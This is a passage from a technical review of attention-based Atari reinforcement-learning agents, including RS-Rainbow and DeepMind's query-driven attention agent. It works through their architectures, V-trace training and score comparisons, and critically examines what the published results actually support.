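The larger problem in Space Invaders is that the rerun scored less than a sixth of the published result. Against the published score, RS-Rainbow's lead is only 881 points, or about 5%. Scores in this game vary widely. When Nikulin and colleagues trained five copies of one agent, its test scores had a standard deviation of 13,230. If RS-Rainbow's scores varied as much, an average over 200 games would have a standard error of about 940 points, which is more than the lead.

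In Seaquest, the rerun scored 4.6 times as much as the published Rainbow. The two versions should be the same agent, yet their scores differ by large factors in both games, and in opposite directions. RS-Rainbow's Seaquest score is more than three times the higher of the two, and its Beam Rider score is 51% above the higher one. These results are the strongest signs in the table of a real improvement. But the 2018 version reports no repeated training runs, and the 200 test games measure how well one trained agent plays, not how much the result would change if training were repeated.

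The choice between softmax and sigmoid also makes the comparison less even. Hessel and colleagues kept Rainbow's settings the same in all 57 games, while Yang and colleagues varied this choice by game. The two games with a sigmoid also have the largest gains over the rerun. RS-Rainbow adds L2 normalisation along with the region weights, and the 2018 experiments don't separate their effects.

Yang and colleagues state that RS-Rainbow used a quarter of the published agents' training frames. Rainbow trained on 200 million frames, so this is correct if each of RS-Rainbow's 50 million steps was one frame. If each step was one decision, which lasts four frames, both agents had the same amount of training. The paper doesn't make clear which is right, but it may use "step" and "frame" interchangeably, since it gives the maximum game length as 108,000 steps where Hessel and colleagues give 108,000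 frames.

Later versions of *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* extended the evaluation to eight games, most of them again with 50 million steps. A successor, *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025), added an attention mask to a faster variant of Rainbow and tested it on 57 games.

### From "actual rationale" to softer claims

In 2018, Yang and colleagues claimed that the explanations they drew from the gazes "are also the reasons for the observed performance improvements". Their detailed analysis illustrates these explanations with 21 frames from Enduro, Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite. In one Enduro frame, smog hides the road ahead and a gaze drifts off the track. They attribute a small drop in performance to this loss of focus. But smog makes distant cars harder to detect regardless of the attention weights, so it could cause both the drift and the drop in performance.

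The 2019 version states that the method shows the agent's "actual rationale". The design does not fully support this claim, because a gaze shows which pixels would change a region's score, but not which would change the action.

In the archival version of April 2023, they softened their claims and acknowledged that the highlighted map "spans a large area". They also improved the evaluation by training with three random seeds, testing over 200 games, and adding a game from Gym Retro, a library that also runs games from other consoles.

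The 2023 version still lists proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, among the algorithms yet to be tried with the region-sensitive layer. Nikulin and colleagues had already retrained the layer with PPO in 2019 and found no clear gain over a plain network in any of six games.

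## DeepMind's query-based agent (2019): how it works

The DeepMind agent's attention weights depend on the image, as in RS-Rainbow, but also on four queries that the agent computes from its memory before it processes the new frame. Mott and colleagues call the attention layer a bottleneck because the part of the agent that chooses actions receives information about the screen only through this layer. They wanted the attention maps to show directly what information the agent uses.

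### One frame through the agent

At each step:

1. The query network, three fully connected layers of 256, 128 and 288 units, takes the state that the policy LSTM had after the previous step. Its 288 outputs form four queries of 72 numbers each.
2. The agent receives one colour frame, 210 pixels high and 160 wide. A convolutional layer with 32 filters, 8 pixels wide, moves across it in steps of 4. The next layer has 64 filters, 4 cells wide, which move in steps of 2. The result is a grid of 27 by 20 cells.
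3. The ConvLSTM combines this grid with its own state from the previous step and outputs 128 numbers for each of the 540 cells.
4. The agent splits each cell's 128 numbers into a key of 8 and a value of 120. It then appends the same 64 position numbers to both, so the key has 72 numbers, as many as a query, and the value has 184.
5. Each query's dot product with the 540 keys gives 540 scores, or logits. A softmax turns them into an attention map.
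6. For each map, the agent multiplies every cell's value by its weight and adds up the results. This gives four answer vectors of 184 numbers.
7. Two fully connected layers, with 512 and 256 units, combine the four answers, the four queries, the previous action and the previous reward.
8. The policy LSTM, which has 256 units, uses the result to update its state. Further layers turn its output into a probability for each action and a value estimate.

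For one query q, the attention steps are

logit(i, j) = q · k(i, j)
A(i, j) = exp(logit(i, j)) / Σ exp(logit(i′, j′))
a = Σ A(i, j) v(i, j)

where k(i, j) and v(i, j) are the key and value of the cell in row i and column j, and both sums run over all 540 cells. These three operations have no learned numbers of their own. Training shapes the attention only through the networks that produce the queries, keys and values.

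The ConvLSTM outputs 540 × 128 = 69,120 numbers. The four answers together hold 736, of which 480 describe content and 256 describe position. DARQN's single context vector has 256 numbers, all from the image features.

The paper's main text gives the convolutional network three layers, but the appendix describes two and lists their sizes. The grid fits the two listed layers. Their strides of 4 and 2 place neighbouring cells 8 pixels apart, which gives 160 / 8 = 20 cells across and 210 / 8 = 26.25, rounded up to 27, cells down. A third layer with a stride of 1 would leave the grid unchanged, so the grid size doesn't show which layer count is correct.

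With two layers, each cell receives input from a 20×20-pixel patch of the current frame, and the ConvLSTM's filters widen this to 36×36. Because the frame is at full resolution, a 36×36 patch covers only about 4% of the screen, compared with 18% in RS-Rainbow.

### The query comes before the frame

As in DARQN, the agent directs its attention using memory from the previous step, so a new object can change the current attention map only through the keys. The object can affect the next action immediately, because the answers reach the LSTM within the same step, but the queries don't reflect it until the next step, a fifteenth of a second later, when the screen has already changed.

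This order can cause the agent to miss a new object. Suppose a fish appears in Seaquest while all four queries match the submarine and the oxygen gauge. The fish alters the keys of the cells around it, but their logits stay low, so the answers barely change. The LSTM then receives almost no information it could use to form a query that matches the fish. The agent can detect the fish only if some query already matches a fish's features or the place where it appears.

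Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, adapted the same mechanism to photographs, where the delay is easier to see. Their classifier receives the same image at every step. The two-step version sends one query before it has any information about the image and another after processing the first answers. In an Atari game, a query informed by one frame is always applied to a newer one.

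### Why a sum over space loses position

A sum does not depend on the order of the cells, so it preserves an object's position only if the values themselves encode it. Convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, so they add little information about position, although Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the vision network may encode absolute position to some extent.

A made-up four-cell corridor in Ms. Pac-Man shows the problem. The query matches ghosts, so the cell with the ghost has a logit of 3 and the others have 0. Each cell's value has two content numbers: (1, 0) for a ghost, (0, 1) for Ms. Pac-Man and (0, 0) for an empty cell.

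| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen A | Ghost | Empty | Ms. Pac-Man | Empty |
| Weight in screen A | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Screen B | Empty | Empty | Ms. Pac-Man | Ghost |
| Weight in screen B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Position number | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

Without the position number, the answer is (0.87, 0.04) for both screens. The attention maps differ, but the LSTM receives only the answers, so it cannot distinguish screen A, where Ms. Pac-Man should flee right, from screen B, where she should flee left.

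Now append the position number to each value. Its weighted sum in screen A is

0.87 × 1 + 0.04 × (0.71 + 0 − 0.71) = 0.87

and in screen B it is

0.87 × (−0.71) + 0.04 × (1 + 0.71 + 0) = −0.54

(The calculation uses unrounded weights.) The answers become (0.87, 0.04, 0.87) and (0.87, 0.04, −0.54), so the LSTM can now distinguish the two screens.

Some answers remain ambiguous even with position numbers. If one head gives half its weight to a ghost at one end of the corridor and half to a large pellet at the other, swapping the two leaves the answer unchanged, because the content numbers and the position numbers each add up to the same total as before. The answer therefore doesn't show which object is in which place. The agent can avoid this by giving the objects unequal weights or by using a separate head for each.

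For a similar reason, equal weights are a poor fallback. With equal weights, a fish that occupies one cell contributes only 1/540 of its features to the answer. The position numbers also average out to the same constants in every frame, so they carry no information. Equal weights therefore don't guarantee that the agent will do at least as well as one without attention, although a reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, expected them to.

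### The spatial basis

The position numbers in the corridor are one wave, cos(πj/4), where j is the column. The agent's spatial basis uses 64 two-dimensional waves of this type, which stay the same throughout training and play. One of them is

S(i, j) = cos(πui/27) × cos(πvj/20)

where u and v set how quickly the wave rises and falls down and across the grid. Mott and colleagues use four even functions (cosines) and four odd ones (sines) in each direction. Multiplying each of the eight vertical waves by each of the eight horizontal ones gives the 64 channels.

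With v = 1, the cosine falls steadily from left to right, so every column has a different value, but columns 0 and 1 differ by only 0.012. With v = 4, they differ by 0.19, but the pattern repeats every ten columns. Used together, the slow wave (v = 1) gives the rough position and the fast wave (v = 4) helps distinguish neighboring columns.

Because the keys contain the same waves, a query can also select a place directly. The 64 position numbers in the query set how much of each wave to add, and the waves sum to a map of scores with smooth peaks across the screen. The softmax can narrow a broad peak to a small spot, because doubling all the numbers in a query squares the ratio between any two weights. If one cell has three times the weight of another, it will then have nine times as much.

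### "What" and "where" queries

Each logit is the sum of two parts:

what(i, j) = the dot product of the query's 8 content numbers with the cell's 8 content numbers
where(i, j) = the dot product of the query's 64 position numbers with the cell's 64 position numbers

If the position part of the query is zero, the weights depend only on content, and the agent can read the location of an object, such as a ghost, from the position numbers in the answer. If the content part is zero, the query selects a place, and the agent can read from the answer what is there. A query can also combine content and position, for instance to find enemies in the top left corner.

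Mott and colleagues colour their maps according to which part is larger. They first take the difference

D(i, j) = what(i, j) − where(i, j)

and cut it off at log 10, about 2.30, in either direction. They then multiply by the attention weight:

C(i, j) = D(i, j) × A(i, j)

Positive values of C appear red, for "what", and negative values blue, for "where". The formula cuts off the difference between the two parts at log 10, or about 2.30. Because the softmax makes a cell's weight proportional to exp(what) × exp(where), a difference of log 10 means that the content factor is ten times the position factor. For example, if the content part is 4 and the position part is 1, the difference is 3, which corresponds to a ratio of about 20. The formula reduces this difference to 2.30, and with an attention weight of 0.8, C is 1.84. Mott and colleagues introduced the cut-off because the logits often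 differ enormously, and beyond some point a larger difference hardly changes the weights.

White can mean either that the two parts are equal or that the attention weight is small, because C is close to zero in both cases. A head that spreads its weight over a large area may therefore look pale even if position alone determines its map.

The colours also compare the sizes of the two parts, but the larger part may not be the one that singles out a cell. Suppose two cells have content parts of 5 and 5 and position parts of 0 and 2. The content part adds the same amount to both logits, so it has no effect on the weights. Position alone gives one cell 88% of the weight and the other 12%. Yet content minus position is 5 for one cell and 3 for the other, both above the cut-off, so the formula treats both cells as fully "what". A key channel with a similar value everywhere on the screen could add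 this kind of constant to the content part.

### Three heads in Enduro

The published example follows three of the four heads over ten frames of Enduro:

| What the head's map covers | Which part of the query is larger |
|---|---|
| The horizon, then a car as it approaches | Mixed while scanning the horizon, "what" while following a car |
| The road just ahead of the player's car | Mostly "where" |
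| The player's car and the score | Mostly "what" |

Mott and colleagues describe the spot on the road as a "trip-wire" that moves with the player and covers the place where another car would cross its path.

A content query can follow a moving car without changing, because the car's features move from cell to cell and the high logits move with them. But the position channels are fixed, so a map that depends on position can shift only if the query changes. For the spot on the road to keep up with the player, the LSTM's state must contain some information about where the player's car is or which way it is turning. That information could come from the answer of the head that covers the car, or from the previous action, which the LSTM also receives.

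It is more surprising that the map is mostly red over the score, because the display stays in one place and a position query would be enough to find it. The head may recognise the digits by their features, which would let one content query cover both the display and the car. An offset in the content part could also make a position-based map look red.

### Drawing the maps

For most pictures, Mott and colleagues lay each head's map over the original frame, so regions with high weights look bright and the rest dark. This resembles the stretched overlay that Yang and colleagues rejected, but it works better here because the grid is finer. If the convolutional layers pad the edges of the image evenly, as the 27 by 20 grid suggests, the centre of each cell's patch lies within about 5 pixels of the centre of the tile that represents it.

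*Pay Attention to What and Where?* nevertheless shows some highlights that miss their objects. In Space Invaders, one head's bright spots lie above and to the left of the enemies, and another's below and to the left. The paper attributes this to overlapping convolutions. The heads are probably reading different cells around the same enemy, because an error in the drawing alone would shift all the heads in the same direction, since they share one grid. The cells' patches overlap as heavily as DARQN's, with up to 25 covering one point on the screen, and any of those cells could describe the enemy.

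### Training

Mott and colleagues trained the agent with IMPALA (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), a system that spreads the work over many machines. Actors play the game, and a learner updates the network. Each actor copies the learner's latest network, plays a fixed number of steps and sends back the frames, actions and rewards, along with the probabilities it gave its actions and the LSTM state it started from. By the time the learner uses this experience, its network may be several updates ahead of the actor's copy.

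The method that corrects for this lag is V-trace. For the state xₛ, it computes the training target

vₛ = V(xₛ) + Σ γᵗ⁻ˢ (cₛ × … × cₜ₋₁) ρₜ (rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ))

where V is the value estimate and t runs over the steps from s onwards. The last bracket is the prediction error at step t, the amount by which the reward and the next value estimate exceed what the agent predicted. Both ρ and c are ratios, the learner's current probability for the chosen action divided by the actor's, with a cap on how large they can become. The factor ρ reduces the influence of actions that the learner would now rarely choose, and the product of the c factors controls how far an error affects the targets of earlier steps.

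For example, if a single step has a value estimate of 4.3, a reward of 1, a next value estimate of 4 and γ = 0.99, the prediction error is 1 + 0.99 × 4 − 4.3 = 0.66. If the actor chose its action with probability 0.5 and the learner would now choose it with probability 0.2, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the target is 4.3 + 0.4 × 0.66 = 4.56. If the learner's probability is instead 0.8, the ratio is 1.6. A cap of 1 reduces this to 1, so the target is 4.96, the same as if there had been no lag.

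The learner moves the value estimate towards vₛ and adjusts the policy in proportion to

ρₛ ∇ log π(aₛ) × (rₛ + γvₛ₊₁ − V(xₛ))

This is the usual actor-critic adjustment, with ρₛ correcting for the lag. A small bonus (weight 0.01) rewards the agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out, which discourages it from settling on one strategy too early. The bonus does not apply to attention weights.

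Each update uses 32 stretches of play, each 50 steps long. The agent repeats every action for four frames and receives only one of them, so a stretch covers 200 frames, or 3.3 seconds. IMPALA starts each stretch from the LSTM state that the actor recorded, whereas DARQN starts with an empty memory. Information from earlier in the game can therefore still influence the agent, but the error signal goes back only to the start of the stretch.

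As in soft DARQN, the attention has no training signal of its own. The error reaches it through the answer vectors, and the derivatives show how strongly:

∂a/∂v(i, j) = A(i, j)
∂a/∂logit(i, j) = A(i, j) × (v(i, j) − a)

In each attention head, the error signals that reach a cell's logit and each of the 184 numbers in its value are proportional to the cell's attention weight. If an important object has a weight of 0.001, the error signal through that head reaches its value at a thousandth of full strength, and the signal to its logit is similarly weak. The agent may therefore be slow to learn to attend to an important object it ignores.

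Mott and colleagues tuned the training settings on six games (Battle Zone, Boxing, Enduro, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Star Gunner) and chose the combination that performed best on the most games. They then used those settings to train a separate agent for each of the 57 games. Several of the published attention maps come from Breakout and Space Invaders, which were not among the six.

DeepMind also trained agents on all 57 games at once, using population-based training. This procedure runs several agents side by side, 16 in this case, and adjusts their settings during training according to which agents do best. The settings, which included the learning rate and the size of the bonus for varied actions, stayed fixed for the first 20 million frames. The multi-game agents scored lower than the single-game agents in almost every game.

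### Where the design came from

Mott and colleagues name two models as the closest relatives of their agent. One is the captioning model in *Show, Attend and Tell*, whose attention also inspired DARQN. The other is MAC, which Hudson and Manning published in 2018 for answering questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. MAC uses the question to choose where to look over several steps. An Atari game has no question, so the agent has to produce its own queries. A captioning model works on a single still image, and neither model needs to follow motion or keep track of absolute position. The Atari agent needs to do both, so it uses a ConvLSTM for motion and a spatial basis for position.

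The agent's dot products between queries and keys, and its wave-based position channels, follow work on transformers, the networks behind today's large language models. In a transformer's self-attention, the queries come from the same input as the keys and values. Each position has its own query and its own result, so the output keeps the input's layout. The Atari agent uses only four queries, all computed from its memory, and each produces one result for the whole screen.

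Earlier Atari agents, including DARQN, also used memory to steer soft attention. *Learning to predict where to look in interactive environments* (2016) describes another, which combines the attention from *Show, Attend and Tell* with two LSTM layers of 64 units. Its attention weights also depend on the LSTM's state from the previous step. Because of this earlier work, one NeurIPS reviewer called DeepMind's contribution "a bit incremental", but found the experiments interesting. The clearest additions to DARQN's design are the separate keys and values, the four heads, the ConvLSTM and the spatial basis.

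### Attempts to rebuild the agent

*Pay Attention to What and Where?* notes that the agent has no open-source code, which limited the paper's comparison to six games. However, Lovering (2019) independently rebuilt the architecture in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, for a challenge to reproduce NeurIPS papers. The write-up includes code for the queries, the softmax over the grid, the weighted sum and the spatial basis.

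Unlike the original, this version uses only cosines in its basis. These can still tell all the columns apart if they include the slow wave with v = 1. Lovering also leaves the queries out of the listed inputs to the policy LSTM, which are the answers, the previous reward and the previous action. The write-up includes no game scores or attention maps from a trained agent, so it doesn't test the paper's results, but it is evidence that the published description is detailed enough to program from.

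George (2023), in *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, a master's thesis from the University of Freiburg, trained a version of the agent. It played reasonably well in Enduro but failed to learn the longer-term dependencies in Breakout and Pac-Man. George blames the LSTM and replaced it with a transformer in later designs. However, George trained the agent for 60 million steps in those two games, while Mott and colleagues trained for 2 billion when they compared memory-driven queries with fixed ones (the appendix gives this figure in frames, which would mean 500 million steps). The shorter training may explain George's result just as well as a weakness in the LSTM.

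## Whether attention and memory-driven queries improve play

Mott and colleagues compared their agent with two others that have no attention layer, training each one separately on 57 Atari games. Both comparison agents use the residual network from the IMPALA paper, which is deeper than the attention agent's convolutional network. The feedforward baseline computes its policy and value estimate directly from that network's output. The LSTM baseline adds an LSTM with 256 units on top. The human-normalised scores were:

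| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward baseline | 284.5% | 1,479.5% |
| LSTM baseline | 45.0% | 1,222.0% |
| Attention agent | 407.1% | 1,649.0% |

The attention agent leads the feedforward baseline on both averages, but it scored higher in only 26 of the 57 games, with 26 lower and 5 the same. The medians differ because they come from different games. The baseline's median lies between its scores in Enduro (275.0%) and Fishing Derby (293.9%). The attention agent's median lies between its scores in Wizard of Wor (401.1%) and Name This Game (413.1%), but the baseline scored higher in both games (842.5% and 482.3%).

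Mott and colleagues also seem to have left one low-scoring game out of the medians. With all 57 games included, the medians are 401.1%, 275.0% and 26.2%. The LSTM baseline's median changes most because its middle scores are far apart.

That baseline is a weak standard in any case. It scored below 30% in 29 games but several thousand per cent in others. It reached only 2.0% in Pong and 0.7% in Asterix, where the feedforward baseline reached 118.1% and 6,827.5%. This looks more like failed training in half the games than a general limit of recurrent memory, so the attention agent's large lead over this baseline is little evidence that attention improves play.

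Neither baseline isolates the effect of the attention layer, since both have a different convolutional network from the attention agent's and neither has a ConvLSTM. An agent with the same image processing and policy LSTM, without attention between them, would be a closer comparison, but Mott and colleagues don't report one.

### Large wins and collapses

The averages hide enormous differences between games:

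| Game | Feedforward | LSTM | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 8.5% | 0.6% | 546.5% |
| Amidar | 50.9% | 2.7% | 1,138.9% |
| Berzerk | 39.8% | 353.6% | 1,844.3% |
| Breakout | 2,963.5% | 2,917.4% | 2,284.2% |
| Battle Zone | 151.9% | 216.2% | 2.1% |
| Chopper Command | 5,885.2% | 8,622.1% | 12.3% |
| Kangaroo | 178.9% | 174.1% | 0.6% |
| Tennis | 307.4% | 153.5% | 0.7% |

In Battle Zone, Kangaroo and Tennis, the attention agent played barely better than random. It scored below 30% in 13 games overall, while the feedforward baseline did so in 7.

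Battle Zone was one of the six games used for tuning, so poorly chosen training settings can't easily explain that collapse, though settings that did best on the most games could still fail in a particular game.

Two of the NeurIPS (2019) reviewers asked about these collapses, and one asked whether the attention maps helped explain them. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* later listed Chopper Command among the games where the agent's maps are hard to understand. But the same list includes Boxing and Crazy Climber, where the agent scored 743.6% and 643.9%, so a confusing map doesn't reliably indicate poor play. A possible cause of the collapses is the weak error signal that reaches regions with little attention weight, described in the previous section, but no experiment has tested this in the affected games.

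The attention layer did not help when a single agent had to learn all 57 games. The feedforward version scored higher than the attention version in 34 games and lower in 22, with one tie. Its median score was 31.7%, compared with 26.4% for the attention version. In Pong, the feedforward version scored 55.3% and the attention version scored 2.1%.

### Replacing the memory-driven queries

To test whether memory-driven queries matter, Mott and colleagues trained two modified agents on seven games. Both keep the ConvLSTM and the policy LSTM, but the policy LSTM no longer controls the attention.

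The first uses fixed queries, which the agent learns during training and which stay the same in every frame afterward. In the earlier four-region Seaquest example, a fixed query of (1, 0) would always give the fish 81% of the weight and could never switch to the submarine.

The second has no queries. Each cell's logit is the length of its key (the L2 norm, or the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). In the same example, the four keys have lengths 0, 3, 2 and 1, so the fish gets 64% of the weight and the submarine 24%. These weights change only when the vision network produces longer or shorter keys.

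The table shows the final scores, along with the full agent's scores from the main 57-game experiment:

| Game | Memory-driven queries | Fixed queries | Key length | Memory-driven, main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% | 1,138.9% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% | 626.3% |
| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% | 1,844.3% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% | 275.0% |
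| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% | 442.8% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% | 546.5% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% | 3,668.0% |

Mott and colleagues report significant drops in six of the seven games when the queries don't come from memory. The final scores support this in five of the six, but in Enduro all three agents finished level. The feedforward and LSTM baselines also scored 275.0% and 274.5% there, so something probably caps the score, such as a limit on game length. The modified agents may have learned Enduro more slowly, but the final scores don't show which design plays it best.

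In the other five games, the full agent scored between 1.5 and 4.3 times as much as the better of the two modified agents. Its median over the seven games was 541.1%, while each modified agent's median was about 275%, which was its score in Enduro.

#### The reversal in Seaquest

In Seaquest, the agent with fixed queries scored 51 times as much as the full agent. Mott and colleagues suggest that enemies there follow such a regular pattern that the game needs little sequential decision-making. That could explain why memory-driven queries don't help, but not why they would do so much harm. It also doesn't explain why the key-length agent scored only 49.4%, even though its attention doesn't depend on the policy LSTM's memory either.

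Chance differences between training runs may be a better explanation. The same full design scored 546.5% in the main experiment and 28.2% here. Nikulin and colleagues also saw large swings in Seaquest. Most of their agents averaged between about 1,100 and 2,500 points, but one variant averaged 10,052 with a standard deviation of 11,853, so a few exceptionally good results can dominate an average. Both of the full agent's scores are well below the 1,435.9% for fixed queries, but Mott and colleagues list only one score for the fixed-query agent and no spread.

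The full agent scored lower in the seven-game comparison every time, so chance may not explain all the differences between the two experiments. A systematic difference, such as the length of training, could have contributed. In Berzerk, the full agent's two scores differ by a factor of 1.6, which is more than its lead in Space Invaders (1.5) and about the same as its lead over the key-length agent in Amidar (1.7). Its leads in Asteroids, Berzerk and Ms. Pac-Man are larger and are the strongest evidence in the table for memory-driven queries.

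#### The choice of games

The seven games include Seaquest, Berzerk, Amidar and Asteroids, the four where the attention agent beat the feedforward baseline by the largest factors, but none of the games where it collapsed. So the comparison can't show whether the memory-driven queries caused those collapses, or whether a fixed query would have avoided them.

The attention agent keeps some of its advantage over the feedforward baseline without memory-driven queries. In Amidar, the fixed-query agent scored 225.7% and the key-length agent 547.5%, against 50.9% for the baseline. In Berzerk, they scored 285.3% and 334.1%, against 39.8%. These gains may come from the attention layer, the ConvLSTM or the policy LSTM, since the baseline lacks all three.

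### Memory, or change over time?

One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the full agent's queries, unlike the fixed queries, can carry information about the task as a whole and can change from one moment to the next. Either property could account for the higher scores, and the seven-game comparison doesn't separate their effects.

The reviewer proposed another agent whose attention would depend only on the number of steps since the game began. It could attend to different places at different times, but its memory of the game would not affect where it attended. If it matched the full agent, attention that changes over time would be enough to explain the full agent's performance. The NeurIPS meta-review, which recommended acceptance, asked for some of the experiments this reviewer had suggested. The preprint by Mott and colleagues does not include such an agent.

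The existing comparison rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the modified agents' attention can't change over time. Both agents keep the ConvLSTM, so their keys, and with them the attention map, can change even if the picture doesn't. But the ConvLSTM passes information only one cell per step, so a signal needs 19 steps, or about 1.3 seconds of play, to cross the grid's 20 columns. A memory-driven query can change the weights everywhere at once. The modified agents therefore lack a quick way for memory to redirect attention across the whole screen.

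If the agent did badly in the proposed experiment, the reason would also be unclear. A schedule based on step numbers can't follow a player who takes a different route in each game, so the agent could struggle because queries must keep up with moving objects, even if they carry no information about the larger task.

### The same layers under a different algorithm

Nikulin and colleagues tested the attention layers from the other two agents in a more controlled way. They trained several networks with PPO on six games, using five random seeds for each pairing of network and game and 50 million steps per run. They tested every trained agent for 8,192 episodes.

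Their plain network was DQN's convolutional network without attention. They compared it with three others:

- a version of soft DARQN without the LSTM, so the image alone determines the attention weights;
- a network with RS-Rainbow's region-sensitive layer;
- their own design, FLS (Free Lunch Saliency), which also weights the regions and keeps them in place.

FLS turns each score s into a weight with the softplus function, ln(1 + exp(s)). The weights are always positive, have no upper limit, and don't have to add up to a fixed total. For the scores in the four-region example (0, 3, 0 and 1), the weights are 0.69, 3.05, 0.69 and 1.31. One region's weight can therefore rise without lowering the others, and its features can become stronger than they were before weighting.

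The last column shows FLS with its weighted regions summed into one vector:

| Game | Plain network | DARQN without LSTM | RS layer | FLS | FLS, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 6,949 | 701 | 583 | 6,634 | 3,356 |
| Breakout | 618 | 601 | 605 | 624 | 520 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 2,182 | 3,851 | 5,094 | 1,917 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 3,111 | 3,943 | 5,421 | 4,317 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 1,453 | 1,670 | 2,440 | 1,150 |
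| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 2,096 | 2,562 | 9,359 | 1,847 |

DARQN without its LSTM scored below the plain network in all six games. The network with the RS layer scored lower in five and about 1% higher in Enduro. In Beam Rider, both scored about 90% lower than the plain network. RS-Rainbow had scored about 50% higher than Rainbow in that game, so the benefit did not carry over to PPO.

The experiments don't explain the Beam Rider failure. Summing can't be the common cause, because the RS layer keeps the regions separate. Forcing the weights to add up to 1 isn't enough to prevent the failure either. Nikulin and colleagues did this to FLS by dividing each weight by the total, and it still scored 6,584.

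FLS scored higher than the plain network in five games, but Nikulin and colleagues claim only that the two perform similarly. In Space Invaders, where the gain is largest, the standard deviation exceeds the average. Two versions with minor changes to the FLS layer scored 5,673 and 6,443 in the same game, though the researchers judged that these changes made little difference overall. The standard deviations combine differences between test games with differences between the five trained agents, so they don't measure how consistent the training was.

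Breakout supplies only two walls of bricks, which caps the score at 864 and might have hidden a difference between the agents. Nikulin and colleagues modified the game to keep supplying bricks and retested the same agents. No network's average rose by more than 8%, and the plain network, the RS layer, FLS and DARQN without its LSTM still finished close together, between 622 and 663.

These results are only a partial replication of the earlier work. DARQN and RS-Rainbow learn Q-values from stored experience, whereas PPO adjusts a policy using recent play. Nikulin and colleagues also used the default PPO settings, which may suit an established network better than a modified one. Most importantly, removing DARQN's LSTM removes its query. The experiment therefore showed no reliable benefit to a PPO agent from weighting regions using the image alone, but it didn't test the memory-controlled attention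 used in DARQN and the DeepMind agent.

### What summing the regions costs

Summing the FLS regions lowered the score in every game, by between 17% in Breakout and 80% in Space Invaders. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that the sum loses information about position in games such as Breakout, but they did not try adding a spatial basis.

Their own results make Breakout a poor example. It had the smallest drop of the six games, and a later DARQN without the LSTM scored 601 there even though it also sums the regions, so summing doesn't by itself prevent good play in Breakout. The original soft DARQN scored 11, but the later agent had four frames as input, a different algorithm and ten times as many training steps.

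Summing the regions also shrinks FLS from 1,836,710 parameters to 263,846. The lower scores could come from the lost position information, the smaller network, or both.

More recent work makes the result harder to interpret. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that averaging each feature over the whole screen improved Rainbow. If a grid has H rows and W columns, and F(i, j) is a feature's value in one cell, the later layers receive only

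g = (1 / (H × W)) Σ F(i, j)

for that feature. This is what soft attention computes when every region has the same weight. It discards the layout as thoroughly as Nikulin and colleagues' sum, and Sokar and Castro added no position channels. They trained five agents per game for 200 million steps on 20 games, and then confirmed the improvement on 60.

Sokar and Castro attribute the gain from averaging to its effect on the connection between the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer. In DQN, averaging would reduce the number of weights there from 1.6 million to 32,768 (64 × 512). In networks with enlarged layers, they found that many units after this connection had stopped responding to any input, and that averaging reduced the number of such units.

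Much of their analysis uses a first fully connected layer four times the usual width, which makes the ordinary network train badly and so widens the gap. But they also report gains at other widths, and with both DQN's smaller convolutional network and a deeper residual one. A smaller connection can evidently help an Atari agent despite the loss of layout. The convolutional features may retain enough information about position, for example by responding to the edges of the image.

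The two papers' results may point in opposite directions because the papers differ in algorithm, network or training length, or because one uses a sum and the other an average. Equal attention weights may also work better as a fallback for the DeepMind agent than the earlier example with a single fish suggests, although each of that agent's cells covers a smaller part of the screen.

### Attention modules and masks in 2025

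The agent in *Pay Attention to What and Where?* starts with convolutional layers whose filters don't overlap, so each part of the image belongs to only one region. A softmax then weights the regions, and overlapping convolutions process the weighted grid. As in RS-Rainbow, the attention uses no query and the regions keep their positions.

The paper compares four Rainbow agents on 57 games after 50 million frames of training:

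| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 140% | 922% |
| Overlapping filters with attention | 146% | 955% |
| Non-overlapping filters with attention, no later convolutions | 134% | 896% |
| Full design | 157% | 944% |

(The paper prints the two headings the other way round for these agents. The larger figures are almost certainly the means, because a few games with huge scores pull the mean up.)

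Adding attention to the overlapping filters raised the median by 6 percentage points and the mean by 33. The full design has the highest median but not the highest mean. These differences are small for Atari, and the table doesn't show the spread between runs. The paper also mentions that some agents got stuck doing nothing in games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge, which required several attempts.

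The full design also beat the DeepMind agent in six games, with a mean of 1,970% against 1,797% and a median of 1,550% against 1,513%. The DeepMind figures match the scores Mott and colleagues had published, so the two agents were not trained side by side. The DeepMind agent had scored above 100% in all six games, which include none of the games where it collapsed.

Other researchers have chosen the important regions in advance instead of letting the agent learn them. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used human play to identify objects that matter for decisions, then masked the agent's input to emphasise them. The masks raised scores on average. Inverted masks, which emphasised the opposite regions, did worse in most games, and in Seaquest the agent learned almost nothing. This comparison shows that the gain depends on which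 regions the mask favours.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) used an object detector to mask everything except the game's objects in black before a PPO agent received the image. In Ms. Pac-Man, the mask raised the score from 3,174 to 5,880, even though it removed the maze. In River Raid, where the player flies a plane along a river, it made almost no difference (7,849 without the mask and 7,939 with it).

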